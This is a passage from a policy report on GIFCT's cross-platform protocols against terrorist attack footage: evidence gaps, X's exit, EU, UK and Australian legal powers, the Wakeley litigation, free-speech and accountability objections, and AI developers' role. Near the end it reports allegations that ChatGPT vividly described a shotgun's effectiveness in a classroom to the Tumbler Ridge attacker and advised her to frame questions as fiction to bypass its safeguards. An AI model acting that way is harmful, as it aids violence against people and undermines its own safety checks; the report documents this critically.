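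Public evidence that the protocol works is thin, even in the handbook. Gîrdan writes that mechanisms for responding across platforms have proved useful "on many occasions", and cites GIFCT's own posts about Buffalo and Louisville. Those posts describe what GIFCT and its members did, but they don't show what would have happened otherwise, and Louisville is a weak example because it involved only three hashes. Participants in the handbook also complain that the media are quick to spot failures and overlook the many successes in removing content. They may well be right, but only the company that blocks an upload can see that it was blocked, so unless companies publish their figures, outsiders will mostly see the copies that got through.

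Some of the data exists. According to the handbook, GIFCT reviews how quickly it activated the protocol and how much content companies removed, and uses this to adjust the framework after each activation. GIFCT would find it harder to produce a single total, because members count views and removals differently and some collect more data than others. Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold details of how they detect footage, but that reason is much weaker for a count of removals published months after the attack.

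#### Speed and views

Fast removal matters because most of the damage may happen early. The handbook cites research on viral misinformation by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who found that removing content within one to four hours can be very effective at stopping its spread. This is only a rough guide, because footage of a massacre may not spread the way a false rumour does. The delay can be worked out for five attacks, and GIFCT activated the protocol within four hours for two of them, Buffalo and Louisville. Members sometimes remove footage before an activation, so a late alert doesn't necessarily mean they removed it late. But if most members wait for the alert, they often remove footage after the most useful hours have passed.

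Views before removal are a closer measure of harm, but one company's total can mislead. Twitch's audience for the Buffalo stream was tiny, for example, while the footage received millions of views elsewhere. A useful figure must cover several platforms, including some outside GIFCT. It should also separate people who saw the footage once from those who saw it repeatedly, as the handbook proposes, because the second group might include both committed fans and people whose feeds kept showing it.

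#### Reappearance

Old footage can return long after an activation, so a fair test would search for it again after a month and a year, using the same method each time. Campaigners have made less systematic checks. *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026), from the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), says that TikTok removed the videos and seven accounts after GPAHE and a Greek human rights group reported them. TikTok was a GIFCT member by then. Some of the videos recreated mass shootings in a video game, and hashes of the original footage would not catch those because they contain none of its frames.

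The 37 videos prove that such material was available on a large platform in October 2026, but they don't show how common it was, because GPAHE was looking for videos to report, not taking a random sample.

#### Comparison with attacks that had no activation

To show that the protocol itself made a difference, researchers would have to estimate how far the same footage would have spread without it. They could not run an experiment, because no company would withhold hashes of a massacre video for one.

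A simple comparison of attacks with and without an activation could make the protocol look as if it caused footage to spread. GIFCT activates a PCI because an attacker made footage and it is spreading, so attacks with an activation will tend to have more footage in circulation. Many attacks had no activation. The handbook mentions three from 2023, in Nashville, Allen in Texas, and Annecy in France, in a passage about the misuse of bystander footage, and none of them is on GIFCT's list. Ofcom's comparison of Buffalo and Memphis can't measure the effect of activating the protocol either, because GIFCT activated it both times.

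A fairer test would compare members that are connected to the hash database with members that are not, during the same attack. If the connected companies let through a smaller share of upload attempts than unconnected ones of a similar size, that would be some evidence that sharing helps. It would not be conclusive, because the connected companies may also have better software and more moderators.

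The most direct test would use the companies' own records. Whenever an upload matches a shared hash, a company can check whether its own software and moderators had already identified that version. The hash made a difference only if they hadn't, in which case another company's work stopped the upload or at least sent it to a reviewer sooner. Counting these cases for each attack would give a reasonable estimate of what the sharing achieved. The count would leave out the value of the alerts and phone calls, but it would be a far better measure than the number of hashes. GIFCT's public reports contain no such figure for any of the 13 attacks in its database.

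## What happens when a platform does not cooperate?

X, which helped found GIFCT in 2017 when it was still called Twitter, left in 2025. GIFCT said X left "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts". There had been some strain the year before, when GIFCT was concerned about Hamas content on X, according to Israel Hayom's *Tech online anti-terror group issues concern over Hamas content* (2024).

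Membership is voluntary, so GIFCT could not make X stay. X lost access to the hash database, and the other members no longer receive hashes from X's moderators. GIFCT's report for 2025 doesn't show which company added which hashes, so outsiders can't tell how much the database lost.

### Who is outside

GIFCT grew from 33 members at the end of 2024 to 39 a year later. Seven companies joined in 2025, so X must have been the only one to leave. By November 2026 there were 44 members, according to GIFCT. Its *Membership* page lists Bluesky, a direct rival of X, as well as Spotify and Linktree. These totals are a poor guide to how much of the internet an alert reaches, because a link shortener and YouTube each count as one member.

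Companies stay outside for different reasons. Many small file hosts are held back more by a lack of staff than by unwillingness. The host of the most viewed Buffalo video, for instance, had nobody on duty when a warning arrived. Some services of this kind are members, including the file host MEGA, the text-sharing site JustPaste.it and the video host Streamable, which joined in 2024.

Telegram's cooperation is harder to judge. It isn't on GIFCT's list of companies that use the hash database or are preparing to. Yet Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) says that even Telegram follows its removal requests (heise online, *Federal Criminal Police Office*, 2026). In July 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sued Telegram for allegedly failing to remove terrorist videos, and Telegram will contest the case (Stanciuc, *Australia takes Telegram to court over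 terrorist content*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because a company can remove the particular posts it is told to and still leave similar ones online.

Then there are sites that reject moderation on principle, such as those that kept copies of the Halle and San Diego videos. They could not join GIFCT even if they wanted to, because a member has to meet six criteria:

- It publicly bans terrorist or violent extremist activity.
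- It can receive and act on users' reports, and users can appeal.
- It is willing to explore new technical tools.
- It regularly publishes figures on its removals.
- It publicly commits to respecting human rights, in line with the United Nations' principles for business.
- It supports civil society groups that challenge extremism.

GIFCT helps applicants meet these standards for free. In 2025, six companies publicly committed to human rights and three published their first transparency report during this process.

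GIFCT's six membership criteria make it easy to join, but none of them requires a member to connect to the hash database or act on an alert. To meet the criterion on technical tools, a company only has to describe its own automated moderation or express interest in GIFCT's tools.

### Why competitors share, and why one stopped

Companies that compete for the same users and advertisers have several reasons to help each other here, including reputation. No large platform wants to be known as the place to find a massacre video, and GIFCT tells prospective members that joining enhances their "credibility with policymakers, users, and civil society".

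Fear of regulation also pushes companies to cooperate. Israel Hayom reports that GIFCT was founded under pressure from American and European governments. A company that belongs to GIFCT can show politicians that the industry is already doing something.

Taking part also requires little of companies. GIFCT spent about $3.2 million in 2025, including about $216,000 on incident response and the hash database, though staff time for these may fall under other headings. Companies share no user data that could help a rival, and they still decide for themselves what to remove.

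Each company also benefits when the others remove videos quickly, because fewer people can then copy them to its own service. At GIFCT's November 2026 meeting, board members made a similar point about extremists who move between services.

Most of these reasons still applied to X when it left. GIFCT made membership fees compulsory that year, but its total income from members and outside donors was less than $3.8 million, so cost is unlikely to be why X left. Membership also let X make its own decisions about its content.

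However, membership may now do less for X's reputation. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, X presented itself as a defender of free speech, and users who like that might see membership of a body that helps companies remove content as a drawback. This is a guess about X's motive, and its stated reason may be the only one. But the incentives to cooperate are clearly weaker for a company that doesn't mind criticism from regulators, or even gains support from it. They are weaker still for a fringe site whose users come for the banned material.

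### The laws that apply when goodwill fails

Several governments now have legal powers over platforms that will not act voluntarily. The table shows the main powers and their status in late 2026.

| Power | What a company has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU removal orders | Remove a specified item, or block it across the EU, within one hour | In use since 2022; the European Commission is considering a revision |
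| EU duty to report threats to life | Promptly inform the authorities about terrorist content that involves an imminent threat to life | In force |
| Crisis mechanism in the EU's Digital Services Act | Assess its part in a crisis, take measures and report on them (very large services only) | In force, with no known use |
| Ofcom's crisis measures in the UK | Prepare a crisis plan and review its response afterwards | Proposed in June 2025; they take effect only through Ofcom's codes of practice |
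| Australian removal notices | Take "all reasonable steps" to remove specified material, normally within 24 hours | In force |
| Australian industry standards | Run systems that deal with terrorist material, not just individual posts | In force; first court case began in July 2026 |

#### The European Union

The removal orders and the duty to report threats come from the Terrorist Content Online Regulation. It was the EU's first law to set binding rules on how hosting services moderate illegal content, as Albus explains in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*. The one-hour deadline for removing content starts when the company receives the order. An authority that has never sent the company an order before must explain the procedure 12 hours in advance, except in an emergency. A company that persistently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

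The duty to report resembles GIFCT's alerts more closely, because the company has to act without waiting for an order. It must inform the authorities in the country concerned. If it cannot tell which country that is, it must inform the contact point in its home country and Europol. But it does not have to warn other companies, which is the main purpose of GIFCT's protocol.

Authorities were slow to start using removal orders. The European Commission (2024) knew of at least 349 orders from six countries by the end of 2023. Member states issued more than 3,400 between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), which cites a new Commission evaluation. Over the same period, authorities also sent almost 190,000 voluntary referrals, or about 55 for every order. As of April 2025, companies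 had taken down the content in 92% of the cases where they received a removal order.

X still obeys these orders. Its *TERREG Report 2025* lists 15 orders that year and none that the company failed to carry out. But X withholds the content only in the EU, so people elsewhere may still be able to see it.

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission a broader power for emergencies. If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health in the EU, the Commission can require the largest platforms and search engines to assess whether their services are adding to the threat, and to act if they are. The company chooses the measures, and the requirement lasts up to three months, with one possible extension. This power suits a long crisis better than a video that spreads in an afternoon. The Act also lets the Commission draw up voluntary crisis protocols with companies.

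The crisis mechanism covers only very large services, which are those used each month by at least about a tenth of the EU's population, so small hosts fall outside it. The list of very large services keeps growing. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

#### The United Kingdom and Australia

The UK's Online Safety Act already requires platforms to remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. Under Ofcom's proposed crisis measures, riskier services would also write a plan for a sudden surge of illegal content, and large ones would keep a dedicated line open for police during a crisis. That would turn part of the voluntary contact network into something a regulator expects. Companies can depart from Ofcom's codes, but must then show that they meet their legal duties another way.

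Australia can order the removal of particular posts and penalise a company whose systems are inadequate. Its court case against Telegram uses the second power. Telecompaper's *Australia takes Telegram to court over terrorist content* reports that the case followed a year-long investigation into public posts that Telegram allegedly left up after learning of them. VOX-Pol's *Australia’s online watchdog is taking messaging app Telegram to court* (2026) reports that this is the commissioner's first attempt to enforce these codes and standards in court.

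If a site ignores every request, the commissioner can require Australian internet providers to block access to it for a limited time. New Zealand's providers blocked sites after the Christchurch attack without such legal backing. Blocking doesn't remove the video, and people can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Australia's dispute with X also centred on VPNs.

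### The Wakeley video

On 15 April 2024, an attacker repeatedly stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a church in Wakeley, a suburb of Sydney. An 11-second video of the attack spread online. It appeared to have been filmed from near the back of the church, not by the attacker, so it fell outside GIFCT's criteria for sharing hashes. GIFCT did not activate its framework at any level, so X, which was still a member, received no alert from it.

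#### The order

The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, received four complaints about posts on X that day. Her office emailed the company, which replied that its teams were aware of the situation and that she should use its online form for legal requests. Her officials used the form on 16 April, received ticket numbers but no further answer, and issued a formal removal notice the same day. The notice listed 65 web addresses and required X to take all reasonable steps to remove the material.

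X blocked the posts for users with Australian internet addresses but left them up for everyone else. It was the only social media platform to disobey the commissioner, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Independent. On 22 April she obtained a temporary injunction requiring X to hide the posts from all users. Three weeks later she asked the court to extend it.

#### The arguments

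The commissioner argued that blocking by location was not enough, because many Australians use VPNs and could still watch the video. Both sides seemed to accept that X could keep the video from everyone in Australia only by removing it worldwide. Her barrister also pointed out that X removed posts globally when it suited the company. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, he said X considered removal unreasonable only "when X is told to do it by the laws of Australia".

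X replied that no country's regulator could reasonably decide what people in every other country may see. It also argued that the notice was invalid because no reasonable official could have put such a short video in the category of material that Australia refuses to classify.

#### The ruling

On 13 May, Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend the injunction, but his reasons in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024) favoured the commissioner on some points. On the evidence so far, he saw no substantial chance that X could prove the notice invalid. He also agreed that "removal" meant making the posts inaccessible to everyone physically in Australia, including VPN users.

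The case depended on the meaning of "reasonable". Kennett had no doubt that X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts worldwide, as other platforms had done. But the law required only the steps that Australia could reasonably demand. To decide what those were, he relied on the comity of nations, the principle that countries respect each other's authority over their own affairs. Courts presume that lawmakers intend to follow this principle unless they clearly say otherwise. The commissioner's reading would have let an Australian official control what X showed to people with no connection to Australia. Kennett found no clear sign that parliament had intended this.

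He also doubted that the injunction would work, since the experts on American law agreed that a US court would not enforce it and the video was still available on other sites. He responded to the suggestion that an order might at least educate or deter X by saying that the company's "amenability to education and deterrence might be thought to be open to doubt".

#### The outcome

The commissioner dropped the Federal Court case in June 2024. X called this a victory for free speech, while she defended the case as a useful test of her powers, according to iTnews' *eSafety drops Federal Court action against X*. X had separately challenged the notice before an administrative tribunal, and they settled that case later in the year. eSafety said it preferred to wait for the government's review of the law.

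The dispute therefore never reached a final judgment. Kennett was interpreting one Australian statute at an early stage of the case, and parliament could write a law that clearly requires worldwide removal. Human Rights Law Centre's *Powers of Online Safety Act tested in Federal Court case* concludes that parliament should clarify what counts as "all reasonable steps". But clearer wording would not make the law enforceable abroad. If a company's managers and servers are in other countries whose courts won't help, a government can punish the company within its own borders or block its service, but it can't force the company to delete a video for everyone.

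### Does the law support the protocols or displace them?

German figures suggest that law and voluntary cooperation can work together. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) usually sends a company a voluntary request before it issues a removal order. Its requests, which also cover other kinds of criminal content, rose from about 17,000 in 2024 to nearly 30,000 in 2025, while its removal orders fell from 482 to 245. The Bundesnetzagentur, which can fine companies for disobeying an order, attributes the fall to companies increasingly removing terrorist content at the first request (*Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online*, 2026). It did not have to start proceedings to fine any company in 2025.

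Companies probably agree to a request more readily when they know an order may follow. The figures don't prove this, because some companies would have agreed anyway. Orders also carry a risk of error when everyone has to act within an hour. Companies or users objected to only six of the BKA's orders in 2025, but all six objections succeeded.

Laws could still weaken the voluntary system. If companies joined GIFCT to avoid regulation, they have less reason to stay once the regulation exists, and X now does what EU orders require without belonging to the forum. But X is the exception so far, and there is no sign of a general exit. Other companies joined GIFCT in 2025, after the EU and the UK had begun to enforce their new laws, although GIFCT's free help for applicants may account for some of that growth.

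Removal orders also cannot replace the hash database. An official has to find each post and identify it in an order that reaches only one company, while a shared hash reaches every connected company. After an attack like Buffalo, officials could not write orders fast enough to keep up with new versions of the video.

The law is most useful where the protocols don't help, such as with bystander footage or a company that has stopped responding. Even then, it usually applies only within the country's borders. After the Wakeley attack, several other platforms removed the video worldwide because the commissioner's office asked them to, but the commissioner could not get X to do the same even with an injunction.

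## What are the objections on free speech, evidence and accountability?

Regulators worry about cases like X's refusal to remove the Wakeley video. Civil liberties groups and legal scholars worry more about companies agreeing too readily with one another, or with a government, where the public can't see it.

Much of the evidence on these objections comes from *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021). GIFCT paid BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit that advises companies, to carry out the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. The report drew on the views of about 40 people and organisations outside the member companies, including victims of terrorism and others who had suffered from overbroad restrictions on content. It covers GIFCT itself and not each member's moderation, so it can't show how often companies remove posts wrongly.

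### How one company's mistake can spread

The legal scholar Douek (2020) argues in *The Rise of Content Cartels* that platforms that remove content together without adequate oversight can hold as much unaccountable power over speech as a monopoly. She calls these arrangements "content cartels". Companies first pooled fingerprints of child abuse images, which are fairly easy to define and which almost everyone wants removed. In 2016 executives hesitated to do the same for terrorist material because people disagree about what counts as terrorism, but they announced a shared database by the end of that year. By 2020 politicians and researchers were proposing similar arrangements for deepfakes, foreign influence campaigns and hate speech. Each category was harder to define than the one before, and outsiders still had no way to check the companies' decisions.

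Sharing hashes also spreads errors. If a moderator at one company mistakes a news report for propaganda, the report normally disappears only from that company's service. If the company shares a hash of the report, other services are much more likely to remove it too. Even the child abuse lists have caused this kind of damage. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, which keeps such a list in the UK, mistakenly added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most British users could not edit any page on Wikipedia.

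A user who loses a post this way may never learn which company made the original decision. A few large companies contribute most of the hashes, and some people BSR consulted feared that smaller services would end up applying those companies' standards.

GIFCT replies that every member decides for itself, and that adding a hash "does not prompt any direct or automatic action on another member's platform". This describes the rules accurately, but a member's decision is independent in practice only if someone looks at the match before the platform removes the post.

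BSR found that companies rely on the database to very different degrees. Large ones described it as a source of tips to supplement their own work, while smaller ones said it greatly increased the amount they removed. But people who knew the small companies said many review posts by hand because they can't afford automated moderation. If so, the critics' worst case, a small company that deletes every match without looking, may be uncommon. However, this evidence comes from people in the industry, and nobody has published a count.

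Douek acknowledges that cooperation can also protect speech. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one young man in Poland, became popular with people spreading ISIS propaganda. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic, and one option was to remove everything in that language. Joining GIFCT gave him a way to find the propaganda without removing other Arabic posts.

To find out how independent members are, Allison-Hope and colleagues recommended that each one publish how many posts it removed because of shared hashes, whether a person reviewed the matches and how many appeals users made. GIFCT's membership criteria still require only general figures on removals.

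A successful appeal restores the post on one platform but leaves its hash in the database. In 2021 only the company that had added a hash could remove it, and BSR suggested blocking a hash automatically once enough members disputed it. GIFCT's report for 2025 still says that companies "may choose" to remove a hash after another member's feedback.

### Requests that no court reviews

On the day the Christchurch Call came out, the digital rights group Access Now (2019) wrote that "governments should never outsource the regulation of speech to private entities". It argued that when a company makes the decision, people lose due process and governments escape responsibility. The Call also doesn't define the "terrorist and violent extremist content" it asks companies to act on. Countries define terrorism differently, and Access Now pointed out that Jordan had prosecuted journalists under its terrorism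 laws for critical reporting.

The risk arises because a company may delete a lawful post that breaks its terms of service. An official who could not obtain a court order can therefore report the post under those terms, and if the company deletes it, the user has no government decision to challenge. Europol's referrals allow this, because its experts check posts against the terms of service as well as the law. Authorities in the EU use referrals far more often than binding removal orders.

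Officials also make mistakes. In April 2019, according to Douek, the French police unit that handles referrals told the Internet Archive, a digital library, to remove more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda. The list included a page of out-of-copyright books, a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings and footage from C-SPAN, the American channel that broadcasts Congress. A small host with one moderator might delete everything on such a list. Formal orders can be wrong too, as the successful objections in Germany showed, but they are easier to contest than referrals.

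Critics saw a central database as an obvious target for this kind of pressure. In July 2020 a coalition of human rights groups wrote to GIFCT's new director about its reorganisation. Rights and Security International's *RSI Joins Human Rights NGOs in Coalition Letter to Global Internet Forum* (2020) summarises the letter, which said GIFCT should respond to civil society's concerns and consider its effect on human rights.

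GIFCT's main safeguard is that governments can't add hashes. BSR recommended keeping that rule. It also recommended that companies check any material a government suggests against GIFCT's criteria and label it with that government's name, and that GIFCT publish how many suggestions it receives from each government and how many it accepts. GIFCT's database figures for 2025 don't include these counts.

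Some people told BSR that critics exaggerate GIFCT's importance, since governments have many other ways to pressure companies. That is true, and a shared procedure may help a small company refuse requests by pointing to agreed criteria. But this does little for a user whose post disappears after a request through one of those other channels. The European Commission is also planning a database in which member states can flag material themselves, so GIFCT's rule will not cover everything that European police want companies to match.

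Access Now welcomed the Call's commitments to human rights and transparency, and thought the text more measured than Australia's new law or the EU's proposed one. It complained most about the drafting, because civil society groups received the text two working days before a meeting in Paris, where they could discuss how to implement it but not its content. The governments did better with the Crisis Response Protocol (CRP), which those groups helped to draft later that year. But without a public record of activations or requests, outsiders cannot check whether governments have used the protocol to go beyond the law.

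### A database that began with al-Qaeda and ISIS

GIFCT originally used the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS to limit its database, so the database could contain hardly anything except Islamist material, however carefully the moderators worked.

The companies had inherited this bias from governments. Allison-Hope and colleagues noted that national, EU and UN lists of terrorist groups all lean heavily towards groups that claim to act for Islam. Several people said their own political work had suffered because companies restricted activists' posts for using certain terms or mentioning certain organisations. BSR said GIFCT could contribute to the discrimination by doing nothing, though BSR did not blame GIFCT for creating it.

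Nearly everyone BSR consulted wanted to define terrorist content by behaviour instead of by group. Definitions based on groups can stigmatise whole communities. They also miss many far-right attackers, who often belong to no organisation, as the companies had discovered after Christchurch. But a database no longer tied to a list of groups can expand to include hate speech and non-violent extremism. BSR therefore wanted narrow definitions, and recommended that GIFCT agree on a definition of terrorist content first and leave the harder category of violent extremism until later.

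GIFCT has since widened its criteria in stages and now calls them "behavior-based". The behaviour labels at the end of 2025 divided up as follows:

| Behaviour | Share of behaviour labels |
|---|---|
| Glorifying terrorist acts | 75.6% |
| Graphic violence from terrorist or violent extremist events | 16.0% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.3% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 2.1% |

The largest category, glorification, is also one of the hardest to judge. A moderator can check a group's name against a list, but has to interpret a post to decide whether it glorifies an attack or merely reports it. In remarks that Douek quotes, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, listed glorification among the fine legal judgements that GIFCT was leaving to companies. If each hash has only one behaviour label, about 1.7 million of the 2.4 million hashes depend on that judgement.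 So the reform dealt with the objection about lists by giving companies more discretion, which strengthens Douek's objection.

GIFCT's figures don't show whether the database still consists mostly of Islamist material. Some labels refer to groups on the al-Qaeda and ISIS sanctions list, but the 2025 figures don't include a count for those labels. Three far-right attacks, in Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle, account for 56% of the hashes linked to particular attacks, so that part of the database isn't confined to Islamist violence. But hashes linked to particular attacks make up only about 13% of the total.

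### What disappears with the footage

A video of a killing can be propaganda, news and evidence at once. According to Douek, the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses in Syria, had lost more than 100,000 videos by early 2020 because YouTube deleted them. Brian Fishman, then Facebook's head of counterterrorism, accepted that journalists, academics and activists who oppose extremism have legitimate reasons to share terrorist material.

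A company that removes a post from public view can keep a private copy. But BSR reported that American law lets companies hold most removed content for only 90 days unless police ask them to preserve it or produce a warrant. The faster companies remove footage, the less likely it is that an investigator has seen it and knows to ask, and an international tribunal may not start work until years later.

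Other people, however, told BSR that companies were holding so much removed material that investigators could not find the few videos that mattered. Keeping everything would therefore not be enough, because somebody also has to identify what is worth keeping.

The simplest proposal was a central archive run by GIFCT, but few people supported it. A single store of terrorist videos would attract hackers and create legal and privacy risks. BSR instead recommended that GIFCT bring companies, governments and civil society together to press for a "legal carve-out", an exception that would let companies keep removed content as possible evidence. BSR also called for a review after each activation of the Content Incident Protocol (CIP), partly to identify footage that might be needed later.

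At the end of 2025, members were still deleting original files when their retention periods ended. A hash can't replace a deleted video, and at best an exact hash could confirm that a copy saved elsewhere is the same file.

### Who can check the database

In 2020 nobody outside the member companies knew what was in the database or who had added it, and no independent body could audit it. A year later, nearly everyone BSR consulted agreed that it needed an outside review, but they disagreed about how to do one, because reviewers can't see the original content from a hash and possessing terrorist content is illegal in many countries.

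Allison-Hope and colleagues listed three options. Each company could keep its originals for reviewers to inspect, GIFCT could build a central store, or reviewers could compare the hashes with material that Tech Against Terrorism had already collected. They considered the third the most practical in the short term, but it would work best for well-known propaganda. If a hash matched nothing in the collection, reviewers would learn little about whether it came from new propaganda or a harmless video.

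So far, GIFCT's members have done the checking themselves. By the end of 2025 they had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes in the database, or some 48,000. GIFCT's account of the database that year describes no outside review.

A small audit could be useful. An auditor could check a random sample of 400 of the hashes that members added in a year by inspecting the original files, with the sample chosen before the companies deleted them. If the auditor found no mistakes, the true error rate for that year's hashes would very probably be below 1%. The auditor would need legal permission to view the files, but not a permanent archive of them.

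GIFCT published BSR's full assessment in July 2021, and GIFCT's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021) describes the assessment as a guide for all aspects of its work. The table compares some of BSR's recommendations on openness and oversight with the position in late 2026.

| Recommendation in 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish how many incidents GIFCT considered and how many led to an activation | Partly done: GIFCT published totals for incidents discussed and activations in 2025 |
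| Explain why each incident did or did not qualify | GIFCT's list of activations gives no reasons |
| Publish how much content companies removed in each activation | Not in GIFCT's notices |
| Publish who added hashes, and how many hashes members disputed or removed after an appeal | Not in the database figures for 2025 |
| Have the advisory committee publish an annual statement | Committee reports for 2023 and 2024 are public, with a response from the board |
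| Consider giving civil society and academics half the votes on the board | Only companies have votes |

The last row matters most for accountability. GIFCT says that electing Discord and Twitch to its Operating Board reflects the assessment's recommendations. BSR suggested adding companies other than the founders, but its larger proposal was to consider giving companies only half the board's votes. In 2021 it thought GIFCT was too young for that change and recommended a review after two years. Some civil society groups didn't want seats because they feared that the companies would co-opt them. In November 2026 GIFCT announced another elected seat, again for a member company.

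Outsiders have had an advisory role instead. GIFCT's *Governance* describes the Independent Advisory Committee as it stood before the latest change. Most members came from civil society, broadly defined to include researchers and technical experts, and the chair could not represent a government. The governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand had seats. Government members had to belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promote human rights online. That rule keeps out governments that might use GIFCT to silence critics. But it also helps explain why no government from Africa, Asia or Latin America had a seat, even though GIFCT now responds to many attacks there.

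On 18 November 2026 GIFCT announced a new Independent Advisory Council, describing the change as a move towards a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". More expertise could improve the advice, but it will not make the board more accountable unless the council can publish its criticism and expect an answer. BSR had asked for a published exchange in which the committee made formal recommendations and the board replied. Some of the people BSR consulted feared "consultation theater", in which outsiders attend meetings but change nothing.

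### Emergency activations and everyday removals

The objections about definitions and shared power apply mainly to the permanent database. Most of its hashes come from everyday moderation, where companies have to judge whether a post glorifies terrorism. During a Perpetrator Content Incident (PCI), companies look for material that a known attacker made as part of a known attack, which leaves less room for political judgement. Some room remains, as was clear when GIFCT classified the Hamas attack without explaining why.

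In an emergency, companies are more likely to make mistakes about context, such as removing a news report because it contains a few seconds of the attacker's video. A company that blocks every match in the first hours will block some of these reports, which may be acceptable when the aim is to stop a massacre video. Blocking every match is much harder to justify five years later, when the clip might be part of a documentary. The hashes stay in the database after the activation ends, so members should review how they treat matches at that point.

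Government pressure is a bigger concern in an emergency than in everyday moderation, because officials contact companies directly, everyone is in a hurry, and a company has little to gain by arguing. The objection is strongest against the CRP because, unlike GIFCT, it has no published list of activations. The Christchurch Call could publish one and, a few months later, add the number of government requests, without revealing anyone's contact details.

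Evidence is usually less likely to be lost after an attack like those in Buffalo or San Diego than in a war like Syria's, because police start investigating within minutes and can ask companies to keep what they remove. War footage often disappears through everyday moderation before any investigator has asked for it. The risk is greatest when a government's own forces did the killing, since the officials who could ask a company to save the video may prefer it deleted.

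## How are AI developers connected to this network and to alert channels of their own?

GIFCT designed its alerts for services where people post and watch videos. AI developers are newcomers to the forum. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined in 2025, and by the end of that year, five of the 39 members offered AI services, according to GIFCT. The large developers also have their own channel for sharing information about threats to their models, and in November 2026 some of them promised to help set up rapid alerts about serious AI incidents.

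### Which AI companies belong to GIFCT

GIFCT's annual report doesn't name the five. They may be Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop AI models and were all on GIFCT's member list in September 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not on the list. Neither were the developers Mistral AI and Cohere, nor Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models for others to download.

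All of these five except Anthropic had reasons to join other than AI, because they own platforms such as YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitch. An alert to Google presumably reaches the people who moderate YouTube, but it isn't public whether it also reaches the team behind its Gemini chatbot. GIFCT's activation notices don't describe what AI companies do during an alert.

An AI company has less to do than YouTube when the alert concerns a video. Chatbot conversations are usually private, so footage can't spread between users as it does in a social media feed. The company could check uploaded images and videos against GIFCT's hashes, but many of the matches would probably come from people asking what they had just seen.

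The company can contribute much more if the attacker used its chatbot. His conversations may show how he planned the attack, whether anyone helped him and where else he had accounts. The company can preserve these conversations, pass them to police and tell other members what kind of activity to look for. GIFCT created the Digital Footprint Incident (DFI) for sharing this sort of information.

An alert can also help the company prevent misuse of its models. Staff can watch for users who want to re-edit the footage, translate a manifesto or recreate the killings. If people are asking the chatbot whether an attack is over, staff can check that it isn't repeating a false rumour.

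### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

After a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI had information about the attacker, some of which it had held for eight months. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, according to DW. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

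GIFCT lists Tumbler Ridge as an Incident Advisory dated 11 February. Members could therefore receive updates but not share hashes. OpenAI doesn't appear to have been a member, so the alert would not have gone to the company that knew most about the attacker's use of AI.

#### What OpenAI knew

News organisations reported on 20 February that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling police, and the company confirmed this. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to contact police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required before referring an account to police.

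About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two Canadian ministers, that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times that month.

The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. RED FM's *OpenAI banned Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect’s account prior to attack* (2026) reports that Roblox also banned an account linked to her, allegedly because of a game with a virtual shooting scenario, but does not give the date. These online traces seem to fit a DFI, but GIFCT's list still shows only the advisory.

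OpenAI did contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, as the force acknowledged in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). But the provincial government said OpenAI had attended a pre-arranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting without mentioning the shooter's account. A day later, the company asked for contact details for the RCMP. New Zealand officials had a similar problem in 2019, when they were looking for the right people to contact at technology companies.

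In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised her to get past its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. *Parliament to address AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarises these claims. If they are accurate, OpenAI had a problem with its model's behaviour as well as with its decision not to call the police.

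#### What OpenAI changed

Solomon called OpenAI's representatives to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February. Afterwards he said officials had expressed "disappointment" and that the company had brought no "substantial new safety measures", according to Lethbridge News Now's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026).

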